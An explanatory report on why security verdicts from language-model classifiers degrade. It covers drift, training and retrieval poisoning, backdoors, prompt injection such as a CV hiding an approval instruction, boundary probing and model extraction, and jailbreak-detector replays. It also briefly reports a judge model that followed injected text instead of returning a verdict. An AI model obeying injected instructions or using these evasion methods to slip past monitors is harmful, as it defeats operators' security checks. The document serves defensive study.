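# Model drift, content poisoning and adversarial probing as threats to security judgements made by language models

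## How language models make security judgements, and why a tested judgement can become unreliable

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. These models are best known as chatbots, but companies also use them as classifiers. The model receives a prompt, an email, a file, code or a monitoring alert, and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The label is a security judgement when another part of the system acts on it, for instance by blocking the prompt or closing the alert.

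Developers normally test a classifier before they rely on it, using items whose correct labels they already know. The result applies only to the model and items tested, at the time of the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that evaluations measure a model's weaknesses at a particular moment, and that the assessment may change once somebody develops a new attack. New kinds of items and new versions of the model also appear in the months after a test.

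### Guards, alerts and malicious files

A guard model is a model whose only task is to judge another model's inputs or outputs. Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). It reads a user's prompt, and optionally the chatbot's response, together with a list of hazard categories, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" along with any categories the text violates. Some operators run several classifiers in sequence. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a classifier that uses very little compute to screen all traffic to the chatbot Claude. It reads Claude's internal activations (the numbers Claude computes while processing a text) and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a refusal rate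 of 0.05% on production traffic.

Alert triage is another task, which *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) defines as deciding whether an alert warrants escalation. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks and accounts, often receives tens of thousands of alerts a day from automatic detectors, and *CORTEX* (2025) notes that only a small fraction indicate real threats. Google sells a triage agent, a language model that calls tools over several steps. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports that the agent has handled more than 5 million alerts, by Google's own count.

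In a simple set-up in *CASHEWS* (2026), a language model rates how malicious a single source file appears and reports its confidence in the rating. The file comes from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Microsoft's *Phishing Triage Agent* uses a language model to decide whether an email that an employee has reported is a real threat or a false alarm. Microsoft introduced the agent in March 2025 and has since made it generally available.

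### Two error rates and a threshold

Such a classifier's false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it passes as safe, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags as harmful. Security writers sometimes use "false positive rate" differently. *CORTEX* cites "false-positive rates" near 99% for alert systems, which appears to mean that about 99 of every 100 alerts are harmless. If one event in 100,000 is harmful, a detector can produce that share of false alerts while flagging only one in every 1,000 harmless events.

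The label usually comes from a number. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) uses guards of two designs. One bases its verdict on the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words, and the other ends in a component that outputs a single score. The system flags an item when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse, so an operator can learn very little from one error rate alone. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard for production agents, compares five models and reports that some smaller ones wrongly approved fewer queries on individual test sets but wrongly blocked substantially more legitimate ones. The deployed guard uses a model with 30 billion parameters instead.

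### The route of one alert

Suppose a laptop in an accounts department downloads a program from a web address nobody there has used before, and a detector raises an alert. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how Google's system handles such an alert. The agent waits five minutes by default so that late events can arrive, then makes a first assessment from the alert's own details. If it classifies the alert as low risk, the investigation ends.

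Otherwise the agent looks up the address and the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) in Google's threat intelligence and in VirusTotal, a public service that scans files anyone submits. It finds when the address first appeared in the organisation's records, works out which program started which, and runs further searches based on what it has found. It then returns a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level and an explanation.

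What happens after a verdict depends on the product. Microsoft's triage agent resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves an incident open for an analyst when it judges the threat to be real. Google and Microsoft both keep logs and collect corrections. Google's users can give a thumbs up or down. In Microsoft's system, an analyst can write a correction to an email verdict, and if an authorised user approves it, the software stores it as a "lesson" that influences later verdicts on similar emails. Other operators retrain the classifier itself on labelled items they collect.

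At nearly every stage something can move after the test:

| Stage | Changes by itself | Operator or provider changes | Outsider writes or reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | New software, new attacks, new habits among staff | Which detectors and logs feed the model | Writes the email, file or prompt |
| Retrieved documents | Old entries go stale | Sources and search settings | Writes to public pages and shared databases |
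| Model | Its knowledge ages | New version, precision or prompt | Writes to public text that developers collect for training |
| Score and threshold | The same score means less when harmful items become rarer | The threshold | Reads the score, if the service returns it |
| Action | Staff come to rely on it more, or less | Which verdicts take effect without a human | Reads the outcome, such as a refusal |
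| Log | Fills with newer items | What it records and for how long | Writes indirectly, by sending items |
| Retraining | Labels follow the standards of the day | Which items and corrections count | Writes, if logged items or user feedback return as examples |

### Changes without an attacker

Input drift is a change over time in the items a classifier receives, such as a new style of phishing email or a programming framework that did not exist when the developers assembled the test. Concept drift is a change in which label is right for a given item. If a company allowed a certain remote-access tool last year and bans it this year, the same alert now needs a different label, and the label in the old test set is wrong. *REFINE* (2026) treats this as a basic difficulty of alert triage, because an organisation's criteria change while most automated triage follows a fixed strategy.

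Many security papers use "concept drift" to mean any drift. Sandoval and Topcu, for example, describe their maintenance procedure as a form of concept-drift adaptation, but in their experiments the safety policy stays fixed and the mix of traffic changes, which is input drift. Repairing input drift requires new examples, but repairing concept drift also requires someone to review the old labels.

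Even an unchanged model can go out of date. In *LLM as a Judge*, research on older models by the security company Trend Micro, Burton, Shala and Das asked GPT-4 to check whether another model's answer recommended a software package that did not exist, and GPT-4 failed to notice that it did. The researchers blamed training data that may be months old and incomplete, and added a lookup in the live package registry. The lookup can confirm that a package exists but not that it is safe, since an attacker can register the missing name and upload a malicious package under it.

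A version change is a change in the model, its numerical precision, its prompt or its settings while the task stays the same. For example, *Persona Guardrail* runs its chosen model in 8-bit form, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and time. A test of the full-precision model would strictly speaking test a different classifier. Providers also release updates faster than their customers can check them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that workshop participants named rapid vendor releases as an obstacle to monitoring. It adds that AI systems typically give varying outputs for identical inputs, so a verdict that changes after an update might have changed without it.

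### Poisoning, prompt injection and probing

Training poisoning means planting examples in the data a model learns from to change its later verdicts. It can create a backdoor, a learned error that appears only when a chosen feature, the trigger, is present in the input. A backdoor attack requires influence over both the training data and the item being judged, a combination that NIST finds in no other kind of attack on predictive models. Retrieval poisoning means planting documents in a collection that a model uses when it answers, without changing the model's parameters.

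In prompt injection, by contrast, the item being judged contains instructions to the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text in one prompt and only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Nothing inherent in the model separates commands from material to assess. David C doubts that developers will ever fully solve this problem. Burton and colleagues encountered it with their own judge model, which repeated the hostile text or played the role the text proposed instead of returning a verdict.

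These attacks differ in which verdicts they affect and how the damage can be undone. An injection affects the verdict on the item that contains it but leaves the classifier unchanged for the next item. A poisoned training set can spoil verdicts on items that arrive long afterwards, and deleting the planted examples does not help until the operator retrains the model. A poisoned document remains harmful as long as it stays in the collection and searches keep returning it. Backdoors and injections look alike from outside because in both cases the judged item contains something that changes the verdict. However, a backdoor trigger should not have that effect on a clean copy of the model, whereas an injected instruction may.

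NIST classifies knowledge base poisoning under indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls a resource that the model reads while it runs. That classification fits planted documents that contain instructions, but others only make a false claim, such as that a certain domain belongs to a trusted supplier. A filter that searches retrieved text for commands would miss these.

An attacker probes a classifier by sending it many inputs and learning from its answers where the boundary lies between items it passes and items it flags. This requires what NIST calls query access, but no write access to the training data or the document collection. The answers may be bare labels or confidence values, and a chatbot's refusal counts as a label. With enough answers, the attacker can train a surrogate, a copy of the classifier, and continue searching for errors in private. Probing doesn't change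 the original classifier, which would score as well as before on its old test, but the attacker now chooses new items for their chance of being misclassified.

### Why the alert count does not reveal the loss

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 items a day, 100 of them harmful. Its false positive rate is 1%, and its false negative rate rises from 5% to 20% for any of the reasons above.

| Per day | False negative rate 5% | False negative rate 20% |
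| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful items flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Harmless items flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Total alerts | 194 | 179 |
| Harmful items missed | 5 | 20 |

Misses have quadrupled, but the number of alerts has fallen by less than 8%. If each item independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the daily count has a standard deviation of roughly 14, so a day with 179 alerts is unremarkable even when the classifier works as tested. A month of counts would reveal the drop but not its cause, because the unchanged classifier would also produce 179 alerts if attackers sent 84 harmful items instead of 100. If the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.2% as misses increased, the total would rise to about 199.

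This is a silent failure, meaning a loss of accuracy that the system's ordinary signals do not show. Sandoval and Topcu point to a more complete form, in which the classifier passes harmful items of a new kind. These items count as passed traffic, so the number of blocked items does not change. Other common signals also fail to reveal the loss. For example, the performance page of Microsoft's triage agent displays daily activity, mean time to triage and the computing capacity used, none of which depends on whether the verdicts were right.

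To count misses, somebody has to label items that the classifier passed. In the example, the classifier now passes 9,821 items a day, 20 of them harmful, so an analyst who reads 500 at random will find about one harmful item on average. Before the change, fewer than a quarter of such samples would have contained any. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable labels among the barriers to monitoring, because labels are often late, expensive or impossible to get after deployment. The example also assumes that 1% of items are harmful, and the decline would be harder to notice at a lower rate. With 10 harmful items a day, it would remove one or two alerts from a total of about 109.

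### Kinds of evidence

Theory can establish what must be true of any classifier under stated assumptions, such as how much its error can grow when the data shift by a given amount or when an attacker controls a given share of the training set. Researchers have to measure how often those assumptions hold in practice. They measure the effect of time by training a detector on items dated up to a certain day and testing it on later ones. They can also run different versions of a model on the same items to see whether an update alone changes verdicts, as long as they have measured how much verdicts vary between runs of the same version.

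Experiments with planted content, including one on alert triage, measure how many verdicts change when an attacker controls a known part of what a model learns or reads. They assume the attacker has this access, so they don't measure how easily an outsider could get it. Probing experiments count the queries an attacker needs to build a usable surrogate model and check whether the operator could have noticed them. Tests of countermeasures, including alarms that work without labelled data, check whether an operator would learn of a decline in time and whether retraining repairs it.

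Records from deployed systems are the only evidence of whether such failures have happened outside the laboratory, and how often. They are also the most selective evidence, because a silent failure is recorded only if somebody later labels what the classifier let through.

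## What theory says about drift, poisoned data and learning a boundary from answers

Most of the mathematics relevant to these failures is older than large language models. It concerns classifiers that receive a fixed list of numbers, called features, such as how often each of a thousand words occurs in an email. Many of the results hold only for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products and compare the sum with a threshold. A language model works differently, so some of the assumptions fail for text. But when a proof's assumptions hold, its conclusion applies even to attackers and algorithms that nobody has tried yet.

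### How far error can rise when the data change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one collection of data will also work on another. Their example is a spam filter that learned from the mail of existing users and now has to sort a new user's mail. The same question arises when the old data are last year's emails and the new data are this year's. Leaving aside a correction for sample size, they proved that

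error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ × divergence + λ

An ordinary test measures the error on old data. The divergence measures how different the two periods are for a chosen family of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers that use the same thousand words. Each pair of classifiers in the family has a rate of disagreement on old items and a rate of disagreement on new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair. The best joint classifier is the member of the family with the smallest sum of error rates on old and new data, and the last term, λ, is that sum. It is small when a single rule fits both periods.

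The proof compares the deployed classifier with the best joint one. On new data, the deployed classifier can be wrong only where the joint classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. By definition, their rate of disagreement on new data exceeds their rate on old data by at most half the divergence. On old data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

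Suppose a phishing classifier gets 3% of last year's emails wrong. The pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate changes most between the two years disagrees on 4% of last year's emails and 14% of this year's, so half the divergence is 10 percentage points. The best joint classifier is wrong on 1% of the old emails and 2% of the new ones, so λ, the sum of those errors, is 3%. The phishing classifier's error on this year's emails is then at most 3 + 10 + 3 = 16%, though it could still be 3%.

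Estimating the divergence takes no labels. Ben-David and colleagues mark every old item 0 and every new item 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The worse it does, the smaller the divergence. The bound concerns pairs of classifiers, so this classifier has to come from a somewhat richer family than the original. The bound also includes a correction for sample size, which grows with the flexibility of the family. For linear classifiers with 100 features, a million unlabelled items from each period and 95% confidence, the correction adds about 22 percentage points. For a family as flexible as a language model with billions of adjustable parameters, it would exceed 100 points with any realistic sample, making the bound uninformative.

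An operator whose guard model stays fixed can do better by choosing a much smaller family, made up of that guard's score with every possible threshold. Two members disagree on the items that score between their thresholds, so the divergence depends only on how the distribution of scores has moved. With a million items per period, the correction falls to about 2.3 points. However, λ is now the combined error of the best single threshold for both periods, and it will be large if the guard gives a new kind of attack the same scores as harmless text.

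The theorem bounds overall error, so even a tight bound may be a poor guide to missed attacks. In the earlier example of 10,000 items a day, 100 of them harmful, the rise from 5 to 20 misses a day adds only 0.15 percentage points to the overall error. The model could miss every harmful item and still stay within a bound one point above the old error. The operator could apply the bound to harmful items alone, but would first have to know which new items are harmful.

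### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

The term λ is harder to measure than the divergence. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), estimating it usually requires at least some labelled data from the new period. Two tiny datasets show why. Suppose the ban on a remote-access tool described earlier takes effect on the first day of 2026, and the company's detectors raise the same four alerts in 2025 and 2026:

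| Alert | Right label in 2025 | Right label in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote-access tool on an office laptop | safe | unsafe |
| Remote-access tool on a home laptop | safe | unsafe |
| Printer driver update | safe | safe |
| Known ransomware file | unsafe | unsafe |

A classifier that was perfect in 2025 is wrong about half the alerts in 2026. The first column is the same in both years, and so is everything an operator could compute from it, including the classifier's own scores. An alarm based on these inputs cannot go off in 2026 without also going off in 2025. The bound's terms for the old error and the divergence are both zero. Any fixed rule is wrong about each of the two tool alerts in one year or the other, so λ is 50%, which equals the new error.

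The opposite mistake is to assume that a large divergence means the old classifier has failed. If the company replaces all its printers, a separating classifier may easily tell the new driver alerts from the old ones, and the divergence will be large. But the right label is still "safe", and the old classifier may well still return it.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) states that a change is undetectable without true labels if the right labels change while the distribution of inputs stays the same. The methods in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) are subject to the same limit. They can detect input drift without labels, but they can detect concept drift only where the inputs also change. In one setting the paper considers, a company used to check for drift with labelled data, found this too expensive and switched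 to unlabelled data. The company can reuse its record of past checks, but this helps only if future drift resembles the drift it has already seen.

Drift can be easier to detect when it is slow. *Challenges in Benchmarking* describes groups of items that move gradually until each class occupies a region that formerly belonged to another. The inputs from the first and last months would look nearly identical, but with suitably chosen time windows an operator may be able to follow the groups as they move. This does not work for a ban that takes effect overnight, because there is no gradual movement to follow.

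Later theory has not removed the need for labels. *On $f$-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace λ with a term that measures how badly the right labelling rule for one period would do on the other, but computing that term still requires knowing both rules. A modest number of new labels can help a lot. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a mixture of old and new data, with errors on new data weighted by α and errors on old data by 1 − α. The part of the bound that comes from drift is multiplied by 1 − α, so at α = 0.8 a fifth of it remains. But the classifier then depends heavily on a small sample. In their experiments on judging whether a review is positive or negative, intermediate weights did better than using only old data, using only new data, or counting every example equally.

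All these results compare two fixed distributions, but attackers change what they send once they encounter a classifier. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) applies the same lemma about disagreement to people who respond to the classifier that judges them, so the new data depend on which classifier the operator deploys. An operator who compares two candidate guards on this month's attacks is using data that will soon be out of date, because attackers will adapt to whichever guard is deployed.

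The inputs to the bound could be whole emails rather than numerical features, but text has no obvious family of classifiers for measuring the divergence. One family might treat two emails that differ only in the word "not" as almost identical, and another might separate them easily, so the same month of traffic can show large or small drift depending on the family chosen. The numerical ceiling is therefore of little use for a language model as a whole. The argument from the two datasets still applies to language models, because it doesn't depend on how the alerts are represented. If the operator writes the company's policy into the prompt, a new policy reaches the model only when a person notices the change and edits the prompt.

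### How much planted data a learner can tolerate

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analysed a learning algorithm that receives labelled examples one at a time. Most are genuine, but with a fixed probability an adversary replaces the example with one of their choice. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of genuine examples and the internal state of the algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee false negative and false positive rates both below e unless the probability of a malicious example is below e/(1 + e). For a target of 5%, that limit is about 4.8%. It holds for nearly every family of rules, however much data or computing time the algorithm has.

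The proof constructs two situations that look the same. Suppose that among every 21 training examples labelled harmful, 19 are ordinary malware, one is a script of rare type A and one is a script of rare type B. The attacker planted one of the 21, and the other 20 are genuine. The planted example is B if A is really harmful and B harmless, and A if the reverse is true. The examples labelled harmless are ambiguous in the same way, with A and B again appearing once each. The data fit both situations equally well, so the algorithm has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it misses one in 20 genuine harmful items. Collecting 21 million examples would not help, because A and B would still occur equally often under each label.

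A small trusted sample would help, because the proof works only if the attacker can write to every source of training examples. If the operator has 100 harmful examples from a source that outsiders cannot write to, the genuine rare type should appear among them about five times, and the chance that it never appears is below 1%.

In a real system, an attacker who controls 5% of the examples, just above the 4.8% limit, may achieve very little without the knowledge that the theorem assumes. A share below the limit does not prove that the system is safe either. Kearns and Li do show that, for any finite family of rules, searching all of them and picking one with nearly the fewest disagreements with the examples succeeds if the malicious share is below e/4, or 1.25% for a 5% target. This search can take impractically long. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* studies faster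 methods for linear classifiers whose boundary keeps a minimum distance, the margin, from all genuine examples. Earlier fast methods tolerated a share proportional to e times the margin, so a margin of 0.1 reduces the tolerable share roughly tenfold. The new algorithm does somewhat better, but methods that minimise a convex substitute for the number of errors, a standard approach in machine learning, cannot match it.

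Random labelling mistakes are much less dangerous than planted ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy when labels are wrong at random, as long as the share of wrong labels stays clearly below one half. When an adversary corrupts the data, the error essentially cannot be reduced below the noise rate, the share of data that is corrupted. An analyst who mislabels 10% of alerts at random may therefore do less harm than an attacker who controls 5% of them. But analysts do not err at random, and if they all misjudge the same unfamiliar tool, their errors resemble planted ones.

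An algorithm that learns from only one class tolerates less malicious data. Kearns and Li consider rules of the form "all of these features are present" over n yes-or-no features. For these rules, an algorithm that sees only harmful examples, or only harmless ones, tolerates a malicious share below e/(n − 1). With 101 features and a target error of 5%, the limit is one example in 2,000. Anomaly detectors usually learn from normal traffic alone, so this limit is closer to their situation than the 4.8% limit.

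The theorem sets no minimum on the amount of poisoned data a backdoor needs, because it covers only error on items drawn from the same distribution as the genuine training examples. A trigger that never occurs in ordinary traffic adds nothing to that error, even if the classifier passes every harmful item that contains it. In some experiments, a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough to create a backdoor, however large the rest of the training set.

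The share of planted data is hard to define for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that training sets may span much of the internet, with no clear boundaries between data points. A web page that repeats a false claim 100 times could count as one example or as 100. Developers also train these models in several stages, and a later stage can overwrite what an attacker planted in an earlier one. Finally, Kearns and Li assume that a correct rule exists, whereas "harmful" has no formal definition that would settle every case. Kearns and Li's percentages therefore do not carry over to language models, but the ambiguity they describe still applies, because a model whose data support two rules equally well has no basis for choosing between them, whatever its design.

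### Detectors that keep updating

Many anomaly detectors summarise normal traffic by its mean and flag anything too far from it. Suppose n clean points have mean m, and an attacker adds k points, all at distance d from m in the same direction. Along that direction the points now sum to nm + k(m + d). Dividing by n + k gives a new mean of m + kd/(n + k), so the mean has moved by

kd/(n + k)

Planting points at distance d from the mean of the clean data moves the mean by d multiplied by the planted share of the data. With 1,000 clean points and 50 planted ones at distance 10, the mean moves by about 0.48. A single planted point at a distance of about 477 would have the same effect. A detector that learns this mean from everything it receives therefore has no protection against extreme values.

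A sensible detector leaves flagged items out of its updates, so the attacker can plant points only within the accepted radius r. If the detector starts with n points and the attacker plants k more at one spot on the original edge, the centre shifts by kr/(n + k), which is always less than r. But each update also moves the accepted region, so the next point can lie slightly farther out.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far this process can go when the attacker knows the detector's state exactly. If the detector remembers every point, i planted points move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Each new point counts for less than the last, and the effort grows exponentially with the distance. If the detector instead keeps the weight of its history fixed at n points and gradually forgets older data, the shift is i/n radii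 and the effort grows only in proportion. For n = 1,000, the attacker needs the following number of points:

| Shift of the centre | Detector remembers everything | Detector forgets old data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 radius | at least 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | at least 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | at least 19,086 | 3,000 |

Forgetting old data also lets a detector follow legitimate changes, so the remedy for input drift makes poisoning easier. Kloft and Laskov looked for a safer way to forget. One rule they tested discards the old point most similar to the new one, which preserves variety in the data. In simulations with 100 stored points, the attacker still progressed linearly, and with many features progressed faster than against the simple rule.

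Capping the attacker's share of the traffic works much better. If a fraction v of incoming points comes from the attacker, the expected shift never exceeds v/(1 − v) radii, however long the attack lasts. The planted points pull the centre outwards in proportion to v, the clean points pull it back in proportion to 1 − v times the distance it has moved, and the centre settles where the two balance. At 5% of traffic the limit is about 0.05 radii. The attacker would need half of all traffic to move the centre by one radius, and three quarters to move it by three.

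This result assumes that clean traffic keeps the same average, that the detector keeps accepting all of it, and that the attacker's share of traffic stays capped throughout. An attacker who sends a steady 50 items an hour makes up 5% of the traffic when the hourly total is 1,000, but half of it on a quiet night when the total is 100.

A language model with fixed parameters does not average its inputs. The analysis best fits systems that convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compare it with a running mean. Even there, the attacker has to find a text whose embedding lies in the right place. Retraining on recent logs resembles the forgetting detector more loosely. Dropping old examples gives each new one more weight, but nobody has a formula for how far a verdict will move. Stored corrections, such as the "lessons" in Microsoft's phishing agent,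 are not averaged. One approved lesson may affect every similar email, however many others the system has handled correctly, so reviewing each lesson protects the system more than a large volume of clean data would.

### Learning a boundary from answers

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) consider a spammer who can send messages to a filter and see which get through. The spammer needs only a message that gets through and still sells the product, not a complete copy of the filter. Lowd and Meek measure the damage to the message, for example by the number of words changed. They assume the spammer knows the features the filter uses and starts with one message that it flags and one that it lets through.

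A linear classifier with continuous features changes its verdict exactly once along a straight line between two items that it classifies differently. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change and repeats. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the original distance, and 20 to within less than a millionth. Similar searches along each feature yield all the weights up to a common scale, and the number of queries grows only moderately with the number of features and the precision required.

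Scores reveal much more about a classifier than yes-or-no answers do. In logistic regression, a common linear method, the classifier adds up the weighted features and a constant called the bias, then converts the sum into a probability by a known formula. Anyone who sees the probability can reverse the formula and obtain one linear equation in the weights and bias. With d weights and one bias, d + 1 suitably different queries are enough to find them all. For a classifier with two features, that means three queries. If the input (0, 0) gives a sum of −3, the bias is −3. If (1, 0) then gives −1 and (0, 1) gives −2, the weights are 2 and 1.

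In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured how many queries it took to copy models they had trained on public datasets. When two-class logistic regression models returned confidence scores, copying them took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. When the models returned only labels, Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 queries on average. A less exact method needed fewer. The researchers trained a copy, queried the points about which it was least certain, retrained it and repeated the process. After 827 queries on average, the copy matched the original on more than 99% of tested inputs. Hiding the scores therefore increased the number of queries about 20 to 50 times, but at the price Amazon then charged for predictions, 2,050 queries cost only about 20 cents.

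More complex models took more queries. For small neural networks with 20 hidden units, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 5,410 scored answers to reach 99.9% agreement with the original, and ten times as many to match it on every tested input. If extraction still took one query per unknown parameter at larger scales, a guard model with 8 billion parameters would require billions of answers. An attacker has little reason to collect that many, because a surrogate can be useful without reproducing the original's parameters. Researchers have built such surrogates of commercial guardrails.

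A word is either present in an email or absent, so an attacker can't find the boundary by repeatedly halving a range of values. For linear classifiers with such features, Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. But the attacker can evade the classifier without knowing which features matter. If all changes count equally, a reasonable number of queries is enough to find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

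Lowd and Meek tried this against two simulated spam filters, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and set to flag 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated attacker changed words from lists of 1,000 or 23,000. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list, and more than half of the messages the attacker found needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed a verdict, which were 16% of runs with one filter and 28% with the other. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could often get around this, for instance by starting from a different pair of messages.

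Their analysis also includes a case in which probing is nearly hopeless. If a filter passes only two exact messages and the attacker already has one, the filter's refusals give no clue to the other. How easily a boundary can be learned depends on its shape, and nobody has described the shape of a language model's boundary well enough to derive a query count.

Texts also have no smooth path between them, because the midpoint between a phishing email and a newsletter is not an email. An attacker could turn one into the other through 1,000 single-word edits, and ten queries would then find an edit at which the verdict changes. But the verdict might change many times along the way, and the text at that edit might no longer be a usable phishing email. Rando and colleagues similarly point out that automated attacks on chatbots search discrete text poorly, and that human attackers still find worse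 failures than the algorithms do. A low success rate for an automated attack may therefore reflect the weakness of the search.

Varying answers would disturb the halving method too, since one wrong reply sends the search into the wrong half. If 5% of replies are wrong, independently of one another, all ten halvings are correct only 60% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 93% and takes 30 queries, so random variation alone is weak protection. Hiding the features is not reliable protection either. Lowd and Meek's line search fails when a service converts raw inputs into features by a process the attacker cannot bypass, but Tramèr and colleagues found that their retraining method copied linear models about as accurately as before.

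The exact query counts therefore apply only to simple classifiers, but several practical points hold more widely. An attacker learns more from a returned score than from a label alone, and more from queries near the suspected boundary than from random ones. Even if a guard is difficult to copy, it may still be easy to find one harmful text that it lets through.

Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of the current filter would help against one that is frequently retrained. Retraining may make a surrogate, the attacker's copy of the boundary, out of date. Silent updates to commercial models may do the same, and Rando and colleagues complain that these updates keep researchers from reproducing results. But if the operator retrains on recent traffic, the attacker's own queries can end up in the training data. The attacker may then be able to help move the new boundary, unless the operator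 limits how much any one sender contributes to that data.

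## Replays of dated data: detectors trained on the past and tested on what came later

A replay measures how a detector's accuracy changes on data newer than its training set. Researchers sort labelled items by the date each first appeared, train a detector on the early ones and test it month by month on the later ones. They know the right labels of the later items in hindsight, so they can count misses that nobody would have noticed in a live system.

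Many tests instead shuffle the items and hold back a random fifth for testing. Suppose a new malware family appears in August and has 100 variants by December. A random split puts about 80 of them in the training set and 20 in the test set, so the detector only has to recognise close relatives of files it was trained on. A detector that a company installed in July would have had to recognise all 100 variants with no examples of the family in its training data.

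In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that published results for Android malware detectors, with F1 scores of up to 0.99, were commonly inflated. The F1 score combines recall, the share of harmful items that a detector catches, with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and a perfect detector scores 1. The inflation came from splitting training and test data incorrectly by time and from using an unrealistic mix of harmful and harmless apps. The mix matters because precision depends on it. A classifier that misses 5% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.65 when one item in 100 is harmful, and 0.97 when half of them are.

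Pendlebury's team built a framework that requires detectors to be trained on older apps than those they are tested on, with a realistic mix of malicious and benign apps. They used it to re-evaluate three detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

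A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. General-purpose jailbreaks are reusable templates into which a user can insert any harmful request. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 of these jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, all from February to December 2023.

The harmless queries are real and come from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online communities such as Reddit and Discord. The other 3,000 are simulated. Users of the website JailbreakChat used to vote on jailbreak templates, and the researchers used 188 archived copies of the site to reconstruct the votes for 76 suitable templates. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks at random. On average, half the draws were weighted towards the templates with the most votes and the rest towards those gaining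 votes fastest. The researchers then paired nearly every jailbreak with a different harmful request, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

Piet and colleagues built their detector by training a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 as a classifier on the first month of labelled data. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They call this concept drift, but they assume that the right label for a given prompt never changes, so strictly speaking it is input drift.

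The counts behind these percentages are small. A 28-day window contains roughly 360 jailbreaks, so misses rose from about one per window to about 20. Most of the jailbreaks share 76 templates, and one popular template that the detector missed could account for many of those 20. Across ten repeats with different random seeds, the fixed detector's average had a margin of about two percentage points. The decline is credible because the detector's confidence on the hardest jailbreaks fell gradually over the same months, but another ten months of traffic could produce a quite different figure.

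The choice of detector affected the error rate more than ageing did. At a false positive rate of 1%, the fixed detector missed 2.0% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13.1%. PromptGuard is a much smaller model and had to process long prompts in pieces, so the gap has several possible causes. Still, an operator who installs a guard without testing it on local traffic may lose more accuracy from the start than this detector lost in nine months.

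The replay assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or do not adapt to it. The jailbreak templates changed as chatbots began refusing old ones and users found others that worked. An attacker who first tested each prompt against the detector would have no reason to change slowly, or in a direction the detector could track. The replay also leaves out multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks written for one specific request.

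### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Labelling every new prompt by hand is too expensive, so each week Piet's team had the current detector label all the new prompts. They added the prompts to the training set with those labels, right or wrong, and retrained the detector. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the average false negative rate from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as retraining each week on correct labels for every prompt.

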